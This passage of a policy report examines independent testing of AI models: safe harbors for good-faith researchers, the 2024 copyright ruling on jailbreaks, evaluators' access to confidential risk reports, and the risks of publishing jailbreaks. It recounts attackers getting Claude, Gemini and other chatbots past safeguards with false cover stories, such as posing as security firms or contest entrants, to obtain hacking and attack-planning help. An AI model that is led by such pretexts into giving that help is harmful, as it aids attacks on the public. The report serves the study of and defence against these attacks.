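The agreement leaves many people out. SpaceXAI is not a member, so the agreement did not cover it when Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to it in 2025. No Chinese developer is a member either, although Chinese companies make the best open-weight models. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes the Forum's mandate as a mechanism linking industry, civil society and government, but the 2025 agreement was restricted to member firms. An independent tester who reports a flaw to one member therefore cannot know whether the others hear of it. The Forum also meant the agreement only for major risks to national security and public safety, so a flaw that makes six companies' chatbots encourage eating disorders would probably not qualify.

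In February the Frontier Model Forum said it would try sharing with non-members, beginning with other frontier AI companies. It also plans to offer the wider safety community some tools it considers too sensitive to release publicly. Governments depend on the developers' goodwill. In a May policy brief, Frontier Model Forum (2026) described how a developer might brief an agency on a new capability or early results from its own red-teaming, with the two sides agreeing on what would be useful to share. The Forum also asked for clearer legal protections for sharing, which suggests that some find the existing ones inadequate.

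Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, is more sceptical. Cotra works with METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, but was writing in a personal capacity. She argues that companies find it very hard, socially and legally, to share details of their safety work privately with competitors, and that they learn about one another mainly from what they publish. She is writing about the risk of humans losing control of AI, where the useful information is often a long account of how a company trains or monitors its models. A jailbreak is easier to pass on, so the Forum could be succeeding with jailbreaks even if Cotra is right about these longer accounts.

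### What the public does not hear

The most serious objection to closed testing is that it lets a developer choose which of its flaws the public hears about. A company that hides a jailbreak to protect people from terrorists also protects itself from embarrassment, and an outsider usually can't tell which motive decided the matter.

METR's recent work for Anthropic gives some evidence on this. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions. They worked from Anthropic's internal report and did not inspect its systems. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence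 suggested.

The review concerned misbehaving models rather than jailbreaks, but it matters here because monitoring is one of the safeguards that the case for closed testing relies on. The public version, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), has a long appendix on how the company monitors internal use of its models, including a section on important limitations, but a reader could have read all of it and still formed too favourable an impression of the monitoring.

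Defenders of confidentiality can fairly reply that METR saw the examples because Anthropic could show them in confidence. If the company had expected to publish everything, it might have left the examples out of the internal report or refused to let METR read it. The public also learned of the problem, since METR described the gap in a public review. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions before publication.

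This reply justifies showing evaluators more than the public sees, but it is less convincing as a reason to leave the final decision to the developer. Anthropic was generous in how it used its veto in October, but a company facing a more damaging review might not be. Readers who know only that the withheld examples were unfavourable also cannot judge how serious they were.

For its next assessment, METR had much better access but could publish less of what it saw. Anthropic had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, and the team studied how far AI was speeding up the company's research. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could state their main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it meant to remove information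 "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a different reason from keeping a weapons jailbreak from terrorists. Anthropic could argue that helping rivals move faster is also dangerous, but the redactions would protect its commercial lead too.

Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its private report but sounded more certain, and the difference was not trivial. Brinsa recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that Anthropic told the public in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In the private report, it put its central estimate just below a factor of two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed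 the company's early warning threshold.

METR had negotiated the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material. It also published a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers knew roughly what was missing. Cotra wants far more disclosure, arguing that outside scientists should be able to read an evaluator's evidence and reach their own view, partly because otherwise nobody can tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. She accepts that some redactions are unavoidable, and notes that METR withheld its own prompts and code from an earlier investigation.

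Bounty participants appear to have less freedom than METR. OpenAI's NDA covers both findings and communications, so a tester who broke the biological safeguards and thought the company had done too little about it apparently could not even tell the public that they had found a flaw.

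## What counts as good-faith AI research

Companies usually promise protection only to people who act in good faith, whether their testing is private or open to everyone, and nobody has settled what good faith means for AI research. The main US texts derive from a definition of good-faith security research that the Register of Copyrights, the head of the US Copyright Office, recommended in 2021. The Department of Justice's *9-48.000*, a section of its manual for prosecutors, has used that definition since May 2022. Longpre and colleagues extended it to AI safety in their 2024 proposal. HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* rewords it for AI.

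| | Department of Justice | Longpre and colleagues | HackerOne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Testing for, investigating or correcting security flaws | Looking for any flaw, including outputs that the usage policy forbids | Looking for a flaw, vulnerability or "unintended outcome" |
| Excludes | Extortion; research not designed to avoid harm | Testing outside the agreed systems, invading privacy, disrupting the service, publishing too early | Unnecessary damage, taking sensitive data, withholding findings for payment, copying the system to compete with it |
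| Binds | Federal prosecutors | Companies that adopt it | Companies that adopt it, for systems they own or control |
| Who judges | The prosecutor | Not the company alone; in the end, a court | Nobody named |

### Why the security definition fits AI badly

Under the Justice Department's definition of good-faith security research, a person must access a computer "solely" for good-faith testing, investigation or correction of a security flaw, and must work in a way designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public. They must also use what they learn "primarily" to improve the safety of the class of devices or services the computer belongs to, or of the people who use them. Prosecutors should not bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if the evidence shows that a defendant did, and intended to do, this kind of research.

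This suits someone who breaks into a device to see whether a thief could. A person testing a chatbot usually types requests into an ordinary account and reads the answers. They may be looking for racial bias, false medical claims or instructions for making a poison, and probably not all of these are security flaws.

The poor fit matters less in criminal law than one might expect, because the same policy rules out most charges against such a person. Prosecutors will not treat a breach of a public website's terms of service as a crime in itself. They must be ready to prove that the defendant knowingly entered a computer, or part of one, that was off limits. Misusing a service the defendant was allowed to use is not enough. Getting a model to give an answer it should have refused is, at worst, misuse of a service, while tricking an AI agent into opening another customer's files is much closer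 to ordinary hacking.

Once a tester has received and understood a company's clear written demand to stop, the Department regards any further access as unauthorized. The tester would then need to meet the good-faith definition, which might not cover research on bias. Even a tester who meets it can't enforce the policy in court, and the policy doesn't prevent state prosecutors from bringing charges or companies from suing.

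### What the AI versions change

Longpre and colleagues keep the Justice Department's wording but apply it to any unwanted behaviour of an AI system, and they rely mainly on a list of duties. Testers must stay within the systems the company has opened to testing, report flaws promptly, and avoid disrupting the service or spoiling it for other users. If they come across another person's data, they must stop, report it at once and delete every copy.

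These duties come from conventional bug hunting, so they include an instruction for handling stray personal data but none for handling directions for making a toxin. The list is only a minimum, so a company could add such an instruction.

HackerOne changed the definition itself. Its statement covers "accessing or using" an AI system, and a tester may look for an "unintended outcome" as well as a flaw, which plainly includes a biased or dangerous answer. HackerOne also dropped the word "solely", so testers can have other motives as long as they use the results primarily for safety. The statement still says, as the security version does, that the results should benefit the AI system or "those who use" it, but job applicants rejected by a biased screening program are not its users. It would be petty for a company to rely on this wording, but a drafter could fix it in a few words.

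A more serious limit is that the promise applies only to research "reported to us while this program is active". Read literally, this gives no protection to someone who tests a model for a week and finds nothing to report. The statement exempts testers "on a limited basis" from terms of service that would interfere with their research, but it contains no explicit promise to keep their accounts open. HackerOne (2026) presented the statement as removing uncertainty on both sides, which seems optimistic.

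HackerOne's advice to its clients is more generous than the statement they adopt. It recommends that protection apply by default and that companies never withdraw it retroactively. HackerOne also advises companies not to decide alone whether research was in good faith. If a company and a tester cannot agree, they should consult best practices and standards. Conventional security research has plenty of these, but Longpre and colleagues found that AI researchers' ideas of the basic norms varied widely, even on whether to notify a company before publishing, so appealing to best practices might not resolve many disputes about AI research.

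A company's own policy can define good faith more narrowly. When HackerOne launched its statement, CyberScoop reported that Anthropic's disclosure policy defined good faith as testing "for the sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability. The policy required testers to do only the minimum needed to prove the vulnerability existed, and to coordinate with Anthropic before telling anyone else. Even a careful researcher studying political bias would struggle to meet that definition.

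### The copyright rulemaking

US officials have examined the legal position of AI testers most closely in a dispute over copyright. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans getting around technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular uses on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. Conventional security research already has an exemption. To get a new one, petitioners must show that the ban will more likely than not hinder lawful uses over the next three years.

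The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) covers a 2023 petition by Jonathan Weiss for an exemption for research into bias in generative AI models. HackerOne and two policy groups, the Hacking Policy Council and OpenPolicy, wanted the exemption to cover other harmful outputs too, such as sexual imagery and copyright infringement. A group of academics including Klyman supported them. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to stress the value of such research.

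The opponents were ACT | The App Association, the bodies behind copy protection on DVDs and Blu-ray discs, and a coalition that the Office calls Joint Creators II. They thought the proposal far too broad. Manufacturers were building AI into televisions and disc players, so an exemption for AI research might let people break the copy protection on films. The opponents also complained that the petitioners had not identified any lock they needed to break. In their view, the real obstacle for researchers was the companies' terms of use, which the Office has no power to waive.

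Shira Perlmutter, the Register, addressed the concern about disc players by narrowing the request to AI systems that companies run on their own servers. She thought the research was valuable and probably fair use. But she largely accepted the opponents' point about terms of use, and recommended refusing the request because the researchers did not seem to be bypassing access controls in the way section 1201 covers.

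Perlmutter considered the researchers' methods one at a time. A researcher who opens a new account after a ban is using a real password, and most district courts that have considered the point have held that this does not bypass an access control. Perlmutter added that she was not approving the practice. Spacing out requests to stay within a usage limit is closer to obeying the limit than evading it. Jailbreaks were the hardest case. She concluded that safeguards do not control access to the software, since a nearly endless variety of other prompts gets through, and that nothing indicated the system processed jailbreaks differently from other prompts. Jailbreaking may well breach the terms of service, but that is a matter of contract.

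The petitioners also had little evidence. They cited a study in which researchers limited their tests of Ernie, a chatbot made by the Chinese company Baidu, because repeated jailbreak attempts led to account suspensions. They also cited the artist whom Midjourney kept banning. But no one threatened the researchers or the artist with a claim under section 1201, and the artist opened two more accounts and finished the project. The petitioners could not name any project that someone had abandoned because of section 1201. Perlmutter did not require proof of threatened lawsuits, but she gave considerable weight to the lack of any concrete example.

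The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that the Register must consult, favoured an exemption. It agreed with her about accounts and usage limits, but thought that a jailbreak did break a digital lock if it made a model reveal its developer's hidden instructions. NTIA was also more willing than she was to believe researchers who said they were afraid of the law.

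NTIA wanted Perlmutter to interpret the existing exemption for security research more broadly if she would not recommend a new one. It argued that biased or infringing output might itself be a security flaw. She declined, partly because nobody had petitioned for this and partly because the existing exemption requires a lawfully acquired device or the owner's permission. Testers therefore still don't know whether such output counts as a "security flaw or vulnerability". A clear answer would have helped them well beyond copyright law, because the Justice Department's definition comes from Perlmutter's office and uses the same phrase.

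The Federal Register's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access Control* (2024) contains the final rule, which took effect on 28 October 2024 for three years. In IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office said that refusing the exemption was not a comment on the policy behind the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201".

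Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that the researchers were denied an exemption. However, the office that advises on exemptions explained at length why ordinary jailbreaking probably does not violate section 1201. Perlmutter even worried that an exemption could imply that anyone outside it was breaking the law. A court could still disagree with her, and her reasoning would not help someone who hacked a login system.

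By the same reasoning, a safe harbor that promises not to sue under section 1201 may add little protection if such a suit would fail anyway. The case is stronger for a promise to waive the terms of service and keep accounts open, because it addresses problems testers have actually faced.

Perlmutter suggested that Congress might want to act, and researchers could also try again. The U.S. Copyright Office accepted petitions until 24 August 2026 for the next round, which covers October 2027 to October 2030, and issued its proposed rule on 28 October.

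### State, European and British law

Recent state AI laws have not filled the gap. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) reviewed ten bills in seven states, four of them now law in California, Connecticut, Illinois and New York. The bills put duties on large developers and create no offences for researchers. None contains a safe harbor for good-faith, authorized security research that uses a frontier model. Such research uses an AI model to test something else, such as a bank's website, rather than testing the model itself.

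Most of the bills require developers to plan for AI-related cyberattacks that could kill dozens of people or do a billion dollars' worth of damage. No ordinary security test comes close to that scale. But Disclose.io is concerned that this duty indirectly gives developers another reason to refuse any request that looks like hacking, even from a tester hired by a bank, though it labels this an inference. Bills in Michigan and Illinois refer to attacks "assisted by a foundation model" and do not distinguish a criminal from a tester with a signed contract.

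Connecticut's law defines a cyberattack as access without authorization or beyond it, so whether a test counts as an attack depends on the owner's permission, not the tester's motives. Disclose.io recommends this definition to other drafters but points out that it is not a safe harbor, since a developer may still treat an authorized test as misuse. The definition would also be little use to someone testing a chatbot against its maker's wishes, because that person lacks permission.

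A tester in Europe cannot rely on US prosecutors' policies or US interpretations of US copyright law. The main criminal risk in the UK is the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which makes unauthorized access an offence and had no exception for research when Parliament passed it. EU countries have national laws based on a 2013 directive on attacks against information systems. According to the directive's preamble, breaking a website's terms of service should not by itself lead to criminal liability, which is close to the US Justice Department's position.

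European bodies have supported outside testing of conventional software. HackerOne cites 2022 recommendations from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, as a basis for its security safe harbor, and lists the UK Ministry of Defence among the organizations that offer one. None of the recommendations it cites for its AI safe harbor come from a European or British public body.

### Four cases

A researcher might open 200 accounts on a hiring website under invented names to test whether its AI ranks some groups of applicants lower. The Justice Department's policy includes a nearly identical example: fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental sites may break a contract, but prosecutors will not treat that breach as ending the user's right of access. The new accounts don't violate section 1201 either, by Perlmutter's reasoning.

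HackerOne's statement would cover the audit if the website had adopted it and the researcher reported the results. Under Longpre and colleagues' rules, the researcher would also have to avoid disrupting the service, and 200 imaginary applicants could waste a lot of recruiters' time. A definition limited to reportable vulnerabilities, like Anthropic's, might not cover the audit at all. The texts that aren't limited to security flaws handle this case best.

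If a tester gets a chatbot to explain how to make a dangerous substance, reads the answer and deletes it without telling anyone, nobody can fix the flaw. The tester has not reported promptly, as Longpre and colleagues require, or met HackerOne's condition that the company receive a report. It would also be hard to argue that the tester used the information to make anyone safer, as the Justice Department's definition requires. A tester who reports the flaw before deleting the answer is in a much better position, although the company may want the text as evidence.

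Whether testing counts as good faith could also depend on how much output the tester elicited. A rule that allows only the minimum needed for proof might permit a single answer, but the closed bounties have asked for as many as ten because one answer cannot show that a jailbreak is universal. The minimum therefore depends on what the tester is trying to prove, and none of the three US texts contains a figure.

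Suppose a company launches a model and a jailbreaker posts a working jailbreak that afternoon to win followers. This breaks Longpre and colleagues' rules whatever the motive, since the jailbreaker neither reported the flaw nor waited. It also fails HackerOne's reporting condition. But HackerOne's statement sets no waiting period, so the jailbreaker could meet that condition by emailing the company a minute before posting. The two sides would then have to argue about whether the post was designed to avoid harm and primarily served safety, and the jailbreaker could reply that embarrassing companies gets flaws fixed. The Justice Department's definition does not mention reporting, but its policy is about access to computers, which posting a prompt does not involve.

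Suppose instead that an equally vain tester reports the jailbreak, waits 90 days, then posts it and gets the same praise. This tester has followed Longpre and colleagues' timetable, but might still fall outside the Justice Department's and Anthropic's definitions on a strict reading of "solely" or "sole purpose", because the tester wanted attention all along. That seems a poor result, since the public benefited as much as it would have from a modest tester.

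In the last and easiest case, someone finds a jailbreak and refuses to describe it until the company pays. The Justice Department's example of bad faith is a person who looks for flaws in order to extort the owner. A tester who began honestly and became greedy later doesn't quite fit that example, but is hardly using the information primarily for safety. HackerOne's example is broader, since withholding a finding unless the company pays may be enough to lose protection. For Longpre and colleagues, the failure to report promptly would be enough to rule out good faith.

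Wanting money is not the problem, or no bounty hunter would qualify. Bounty hunters report first and collect any reward afterwards.

### Judging motive or conduct

Judging testers by their motives can in principle catch people whom judging by conduct would miss. Two testers might send the same prompts, report the same flaw and keep quiet for the same 90 days, while one of them holds back a worse jailbreak to sell. A company that judged only the conduct it could see would protect both. But it would have as much trouble discovering the motive as the hidden jailbreak. Whether it can check a tester's story at all is a separate problem.

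Researchers also rarely have a single motive. Academics want publications, bounty hunters want money, and some critics would enjoy embarrassing the company. If "solely" excludes all of them, almost nobody qualifies. Otherwise, the word must describe what the person did on the computer rather than everything they hoped to gain, which makes it close to a test of conduct. A vague test of motive is particularly risky when the company is the judge, because it will tend to see worse motives in a critic than in a friend.

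It makes sense to judge most cases by conduct, because conduct leaves evidence in account logs, emails and dates, and testers can check before they start whether a plan complies. Motive should count against a tester mainly when it shows in something they did. HackerOne's examples of bad faith, such as demanding payment and building a rival product, already fit this approach roughly, since a company could prove either act.

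Longpre and colleagues' duties are the best starting point of the three, but they need adapting to AI. For example, a tester who has just obtained instructions for a weapon would need to know how many more answers to seek, where to store the output, whether to include it in the report and when to delete it.

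## Malicious users who claim to be researchers

A lie that persuades an AI model to help an attacker may not persuade the people who decide whether the attacker qualifies for a safe harbor. The model has no way to check a user's story, while those people usually decide afterwards, with the account's records in front of them. Critics of safe harbors sometimes argue that because attackers already pose as researchers, a promise to protect researchers would protect attackers too. There is good evidence that attackers lie to models about why they want something, but that doesn't show they would be able to use a company's promise to escape punishment.

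### Attackers who lied to a model

The most serious documented case is a spying campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. They targeted roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

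The group gave Claude a false job title and also hid the wider purpose of the work from it. Anthropic calls the role-play "the key", but it did not compare the same requests with and without the role-play, so it is hard to say how much it contributed. The attack's persistence eventually led to its detection. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organizations and worked with the authorities.

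Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes two more cases. In the first, a group linked to China asked Gemini to find weaknesses in an already compromised system, and Gemini declined to give details. The group then claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag contest, in which security students and professionals attack practice systems, and Gemini gave information that could help an attacker. The group kept using this pretext for several weeks, including for phishing. In the second, an Iranian state-sponsored group developing its own malware claimed to be a student finishing a university project, or someone writing a paper on cybersecurity.

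Google disabled the assets behind both operations. The Iranian group had also carelessly given Gemini a script containing the address of its control server and an encryption key, which helped Google disrupt the wider campaign.

The Chinese group's exchange comes closest in these accounts to a before-and-after comparison, but it is only one exchange. Google points out that the same questions would have been harmless from a real contestant. Answering such questions helps anyone willing to lie, but refusing them all fails the real contestants. Neither company's account shows how common such lies are or how often they work, because a company can report only the impostors it catches.

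### The GAO tests

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and got dangerous help by lying. GAO reports in *Artificial Intelligence* that all four produced feasible information for an attack, each in less than 12 hours. Two gave information for bombings meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two for attacks on the electrical grid. GAO accepts that the information was not new, but says the chatbots turned it into viable plans in hours rather than weeks or months.

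The investigators assigned the scenarios at random, tested each chatbot once and did not disclose which chatbot produced which result, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). Readers therefore cannot use the tests to rank the companies or determine how often an attempt would succeed.

*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the investigators used individual subscriber accounts and posed as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI. They first tried prewritten prompts from sources such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology and academic studies, but these failed on all four chatbots. They then improvised and got past the safeguards with what GAO calls common techniques, which it sensibly did not publish. They had planned to give up on a chatbot after 24 working hours without a result, but they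 succeeded with all four before reaching that limit.

GAO also checked the plans through research, site visits and interviews with experts, including a bomb squad commander. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that one plan had roads in the wrong place and another overlooked high walls that would have blocked the view of the targets. GAO used "viable" to mean that a person could probably carry out a plan made with the information, which is a lower standard than a successful attack.

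In a letter to GAO, Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content by lying about why they want it, though it said it could not verify the findings. Google replied that GAO had tested earlier models. Both points are fair, but they give little reason to think that such lies no longer work.

The testers posed as members of the public, and none of these accounts mentions a claim to be doing research. GAO withheld its techniques, so the accounts don't rule out such a claim. Even so, the tests suggest that attackers can use other cover stories, which a model would still have to deal with even if it ignored every claim to be a researcher.

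### What a legal safe harbor gives an impostor

Suppose Anthropic had offered the broad legal safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues drafted in 2024, and the spying group had tried to claim it. The group had already broken the draft's rules by hacking other organizations' computers. Even if Anthropic had believed the group's story, it could have waived only its own legal claims. The hacked organizations could still have sued, and prosecutors could still have brought charges. In any case, a foreign government's hackers are unlikely to worry about a breach-of-contract claim from an AI company.

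An impostor who has collected dangerous answers but has not yet used them is a harder case. Nobody else has been harmed, so the AI company may be the only party with a civil claim, and a waiver would remove that claim. The impostor gains little from the waiver, because AI companies have mostly closed testers' accounts rather than sued.

The waiver might also indirectly affect a criminal case. A defendant accused of hacking the AI company could point to the company's statement that good-faith research is authorized. The statement would not bind prosecutors, but it might give them more to disprove. Companies can limit this risk by stating that the authorization covers only people who follow the rules. The statement would be little help against a charge of plotting a bombing, because that charge does not depend on permission to use a chatbot.

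Anyone caught using a jailbreak can already say they were only doing research. A safe harbor that sets clear duties for researchers may make that excuse less convincing. Without such duties, people can argue indefinitely about what a real researcher would have done. If the rules require a prompt report, someone who used a jailbreak for three months and told nobody has broken them, whatever they say about their motives.

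A cleverer impostor would report a minor flaw and keep a serious one secret. To guard against this, a company could limit its protection to the testing that the report describes, so that one genuine report would not excuse everything else the account had done.

None of the cases above shows an attacker escaping liability through a safe harbor. Anthropic and Google cut off the attackers' access, and neither company describes them claiming legal protection. Both companies published their accounts before HackerOne launched its AI safe harbor in January 2026, so the cases could hardly show how attackers would respond to it. They are therefore weak evidence against a legal safe harbor, though they are good evidence that models need better defences against false stories.

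### What a technical safe harbor gives an impostor

A technical safe harbor carries a more realistic risk, because closing accounts is one of the main ways to stop impostors after their false claims have worked on the model. Anthropic noticed the spying group through its sustained activity, although the individual tasks had looked legitimate. GAO found that ChatGPT, like the others, had given it enough information to plan an attack, but Brinsa writes that OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and judged that only three fell short of its current policy. A company that monitors the whole account may catch misuse that it would miss by checking each answer separately. If it has promised never to suspend testers, it has less freedom to act on what it finds.

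An attacker can also do a lot of damage during a short delay. At its peak, the spying group made several requests per second. At two per second, an account left open for one more hour could make 7,200 requests. GAO's investigators needed less than 12 hours per chatbot. If a company promised to investigate before suspending anyone, and the investigation took a day, an attacker could get everything they wanted before it ended.

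Suspending accounts as usual and restoring them after review is safer, because an impostor gains little from it except the right to argue for reinstatement. Neither version requires the company to switch off the model's refusals or its classifiers.

Suspensions can come too late even without a safe harbor. According to Brinsa, one company suspended GAO's covert account only after the testing had ended. A rule that delays suspensions would make this problem worse, although an attacker who needs only an afternoon may finish before being suspended with or without such a rule.

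Protection could also help attackers who never claim it, by giving them more honest testers to hide among. In a hypothetical case, a company's monitoring flags 100 accounts a week, five of which attackers control. If a safe harbor encourages another 100 honest people to send similar requests, staff must examine 200 accounts to find the same five attackers. The real effect could be much smaller, but a company that wants more outside testing will need either more reviewers or a way to recognize the testers.

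### Registration and outside vetting

How thoroughly a company checks testers should depend on what an impostor would gain. If it promises only to reconsider suspensions, it can check testers after suspending them, because their accounts stay closed during the review. It has more reason to check in advance if it promises to keep an account open, and more still if it relaxes safeguards for a particular tester.

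The lightest advance check is registration. A tester gives the company a name, an account and a rough plan, and the company can then distinguish that account from the rest, as Anthropic does in its bounty for conventional security bugs. This does not prove that the tester is honest or that the name is real. GAO's investigators used undercover identities and paid for upgrades on three of the four services, so an account and a payment are weak evidence of identity. Registration does commit the tester to a plan, which gives the company grounds to question someone who registers to study medical advice and then repeatedly asks about explosives.

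Registration requires honest testers to give up their anonymity and tell the company what they are looking for before they have found it. If the company reacts badly, an academic may be able to call a university's lawyers, but a freelancer probably has nobody to call. People also find flaws by accident, and a nurse who notices that a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose will not have registered beforehand. A company could let people register within a few days of a discovery, but it would have to require them to do so before it suspends them. Otherwise, anyone it caught could then claim to be a researcher.

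Registration can also spoil a test. GAO wanted to know what an ordinary subscriber could obtain, and it would have learned less if the companies had known which accounts to watch. For covert tests, an outside body could hold the registration and show it to the company only after the testing ended or the company suspended the account.

Universities or non-profits could also do the vetting, as Longpre and colleagues propose. This could have exposed some of the false stories in Google's report. Gemini could not check whether a user was finishing a university project, but the university could have checked its records. A contest organizer could similarly confirm an entrant. These checks would do little to stop a real student with bad intentions.

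People without an institution would lose the most from such a system. All but one of the 23 people who wrote the 2024 proposal list a university or another organization. The exception is Reid Southen, an artist whom Midjourney repeatedly suspended, and it is unclear whether any university would have vouched for him. A non-profit could vet artists, journalists and hobbyists, but it would need funding to do so.

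The non-profit will be tempted to reject strangers if it takes all the blame when a tester turns out to be a criminal, but it may approve almost anyone if it takes none. A reasonable compromise would be to remove its right to vouch for testers after repeated careless approvals. A vouching system would still leave out people in countries where no trusted body operates, some of whom speak the languages that companies test least.

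### Appeals and logs

Review after a suspension suits people without an institution best, because reviewers can judge what they did rather than whom they work for. In a fair appeal, reviewers could ask for evidence that a careful tester would already have, such as dated notes and, ideally, a report sent to the company before the suspension. An impostor can invent a research question after being suspended but would struggle to fake a report that the company had already received.

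An honest tester still loses the account while the company decides. This hardly mattered for GAO, since its investigators had finished, but a freelancer who uses the same account for paid work might not be able to wait a month. Companies could set a deadline for decisions and let suspended users download files unrelated to the testing. They could also let an outsider hear the appeal when the tester is one of their critics, although this would add expense and probably some delay.

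Appeals depend on reliable records, which testers can't assume the company will keep. Brinsa writes that two companies deleted parts of GAO's chat history the day after testing, and that GAO could not tell whether the companies' safeguards or an error had caused the deletions. GAO had the standing to publish its findings anyway, but a hobbyist in the same position might have no proof of the flaw or of careful testing. Testers therefore need their own copies, and companies should be able to recover deleted conversations for an appeal.

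Logging has its own risks. A company that studies a tester's logs can learn about unfinished criticism, and a journalist may not want the company to know which story is coming. Complete logs can also contain dangerous material, such as a chatbot's answers about weapons, which a university might be able to store securely but someone working from home probably could not. For such subjects, the tester could record only the time, the topic and whether the safeguard failed, while the company keeps the answers on its own servers under restricted access.

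None of this applies to someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer, because the developer has no account to suspend and no logs to inspect.

### Verified access for security and biology

With verified access, a company checks who a user is and what work they do, then lets them make some requests it blocks for everyone else. This is a bigger concession than a safe harbor, which leaves the safeguards in place. It also gives malicious users the most reason to lie, since an impostor who passes the check gets a more helpful model.

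In cybersecurity, AI safeguards already block honest professionals because companies cannot tell them from attackers. After redeploying Claude Fable 5, Anthropic said it expected the model's classifiers to block hacking, bug bounty work and penetration testing, in which a client hires someone to try to break into its systems. It planned to keep blocking this work until it had better ways to limit access to "known good actors". Anthropic accepts that security professionals do such work daily, and that its legitimacy depends on who does it and with what authorization. The company also blocks a large fraction of requests that it considers low-risk, to leave a margin for error, and it made that margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

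For security work, an AI company can check at least some of a user's claims. A testing firm can show a client's contract and a list of the systems it may attack, and the AI company can compare that list with what the account does. To pass this check, the spying group that claimed to work for security firms would have needed permission from each of its roughly 30 targets, or forged documents that a call to the supposed client could expose. A dishonest employee of a real firm would be harder to catch, so the AI company would still have to monitor the account.

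A client such as a bank can authorize an attack on its own website. Biology has no close equivalent, because nobody owns a disease in a way that lets them authorize research into how it spreads. A reviewer has to look instead at the applicant's laboratory, training and safety oversight, and ask whether the project needs the blocked answers. These checks are better at establishing competence than good intentions, so they can miss the most dangerous impostors, who are competent people with bad intentions.

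Requiring a contract would shut out independent bug hunters who have no client. The published rules of a bounty program could replace the contract, because they state which systems outsiders may test. Because a record of confirmed reports takes time and skill to build, it could also substitute for an employer. Newcomers would have no record, so a company could start them on practice systems, where mistakes and lies do less damage.

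Unaffiliated people who want unrestricted help with biology are harder to accommodate safely. A company could reasonably refuse them, even though some would be honest. Anyone it refused could still test whether its safeguards hold, because that requires only an ordinary account and a fair hearing if the company closes the account.

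## Whether publishing a jailbreak helps attackers or defenders more

Attackers can misuse even an honest tester's jailbreak once it is public. Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more depends on how many attackers already have the jailbreak, how many more could use it if they saw it, and how soon a fix would arrive with and without publication.

### What each side gains

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) provides a framework for this comparison. Shevlane and Dafoe were responding to a dispute over GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI at first withheld in 2019 for fear of misuse. Critics used arguments from software security, saying that attackers would build their own version anyway and that defenders needed to study the threat. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 and published it to show how easily an attacker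 could do the same. Shevlane and Dafoe thought such arguments suited software bugs better than AI research.

They first ask whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or learning it from one another, and then whether attackers could use it. Publication therefore most helps attackers in what they call a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. A well-funded intelligence agency may be above this zone because it can find its own jailbreaks.

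The form of a publication determines how much skill an attacker needs to use it. A description of a general weakness helps only attackers who can turn it into an attack, while anyone who can copy and paste can use a finished prompt.

Like attackers, defenders benefit only if they lacked the knowledge and can use it. Their gain also depends on how many more people will work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to distribute. Software flaws are relatively easy to fix, because vendors can often write a complete patch within weeks and send it out automatically. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems that offices and hotels use, and the only full remedy was to replace each system by hand.

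A jailbreak of a hosted chatbot falls between the two, because the developer can apply a fix centrally but the fix may be partial.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their main reason is that some misuse of AI exploits people's habits, which are hard to change. For example, faking a chief executive's voice on the telephone exploits people's habit of trusting familiar voices. This reason applies only partly to jailbreaks, because a company can repair its chatbot without changing anyone's habits. Shevlane and Dafoe also leave out the scientific and democratic benefits of openness, so a publication that harms security on balance could still be worthwhile.

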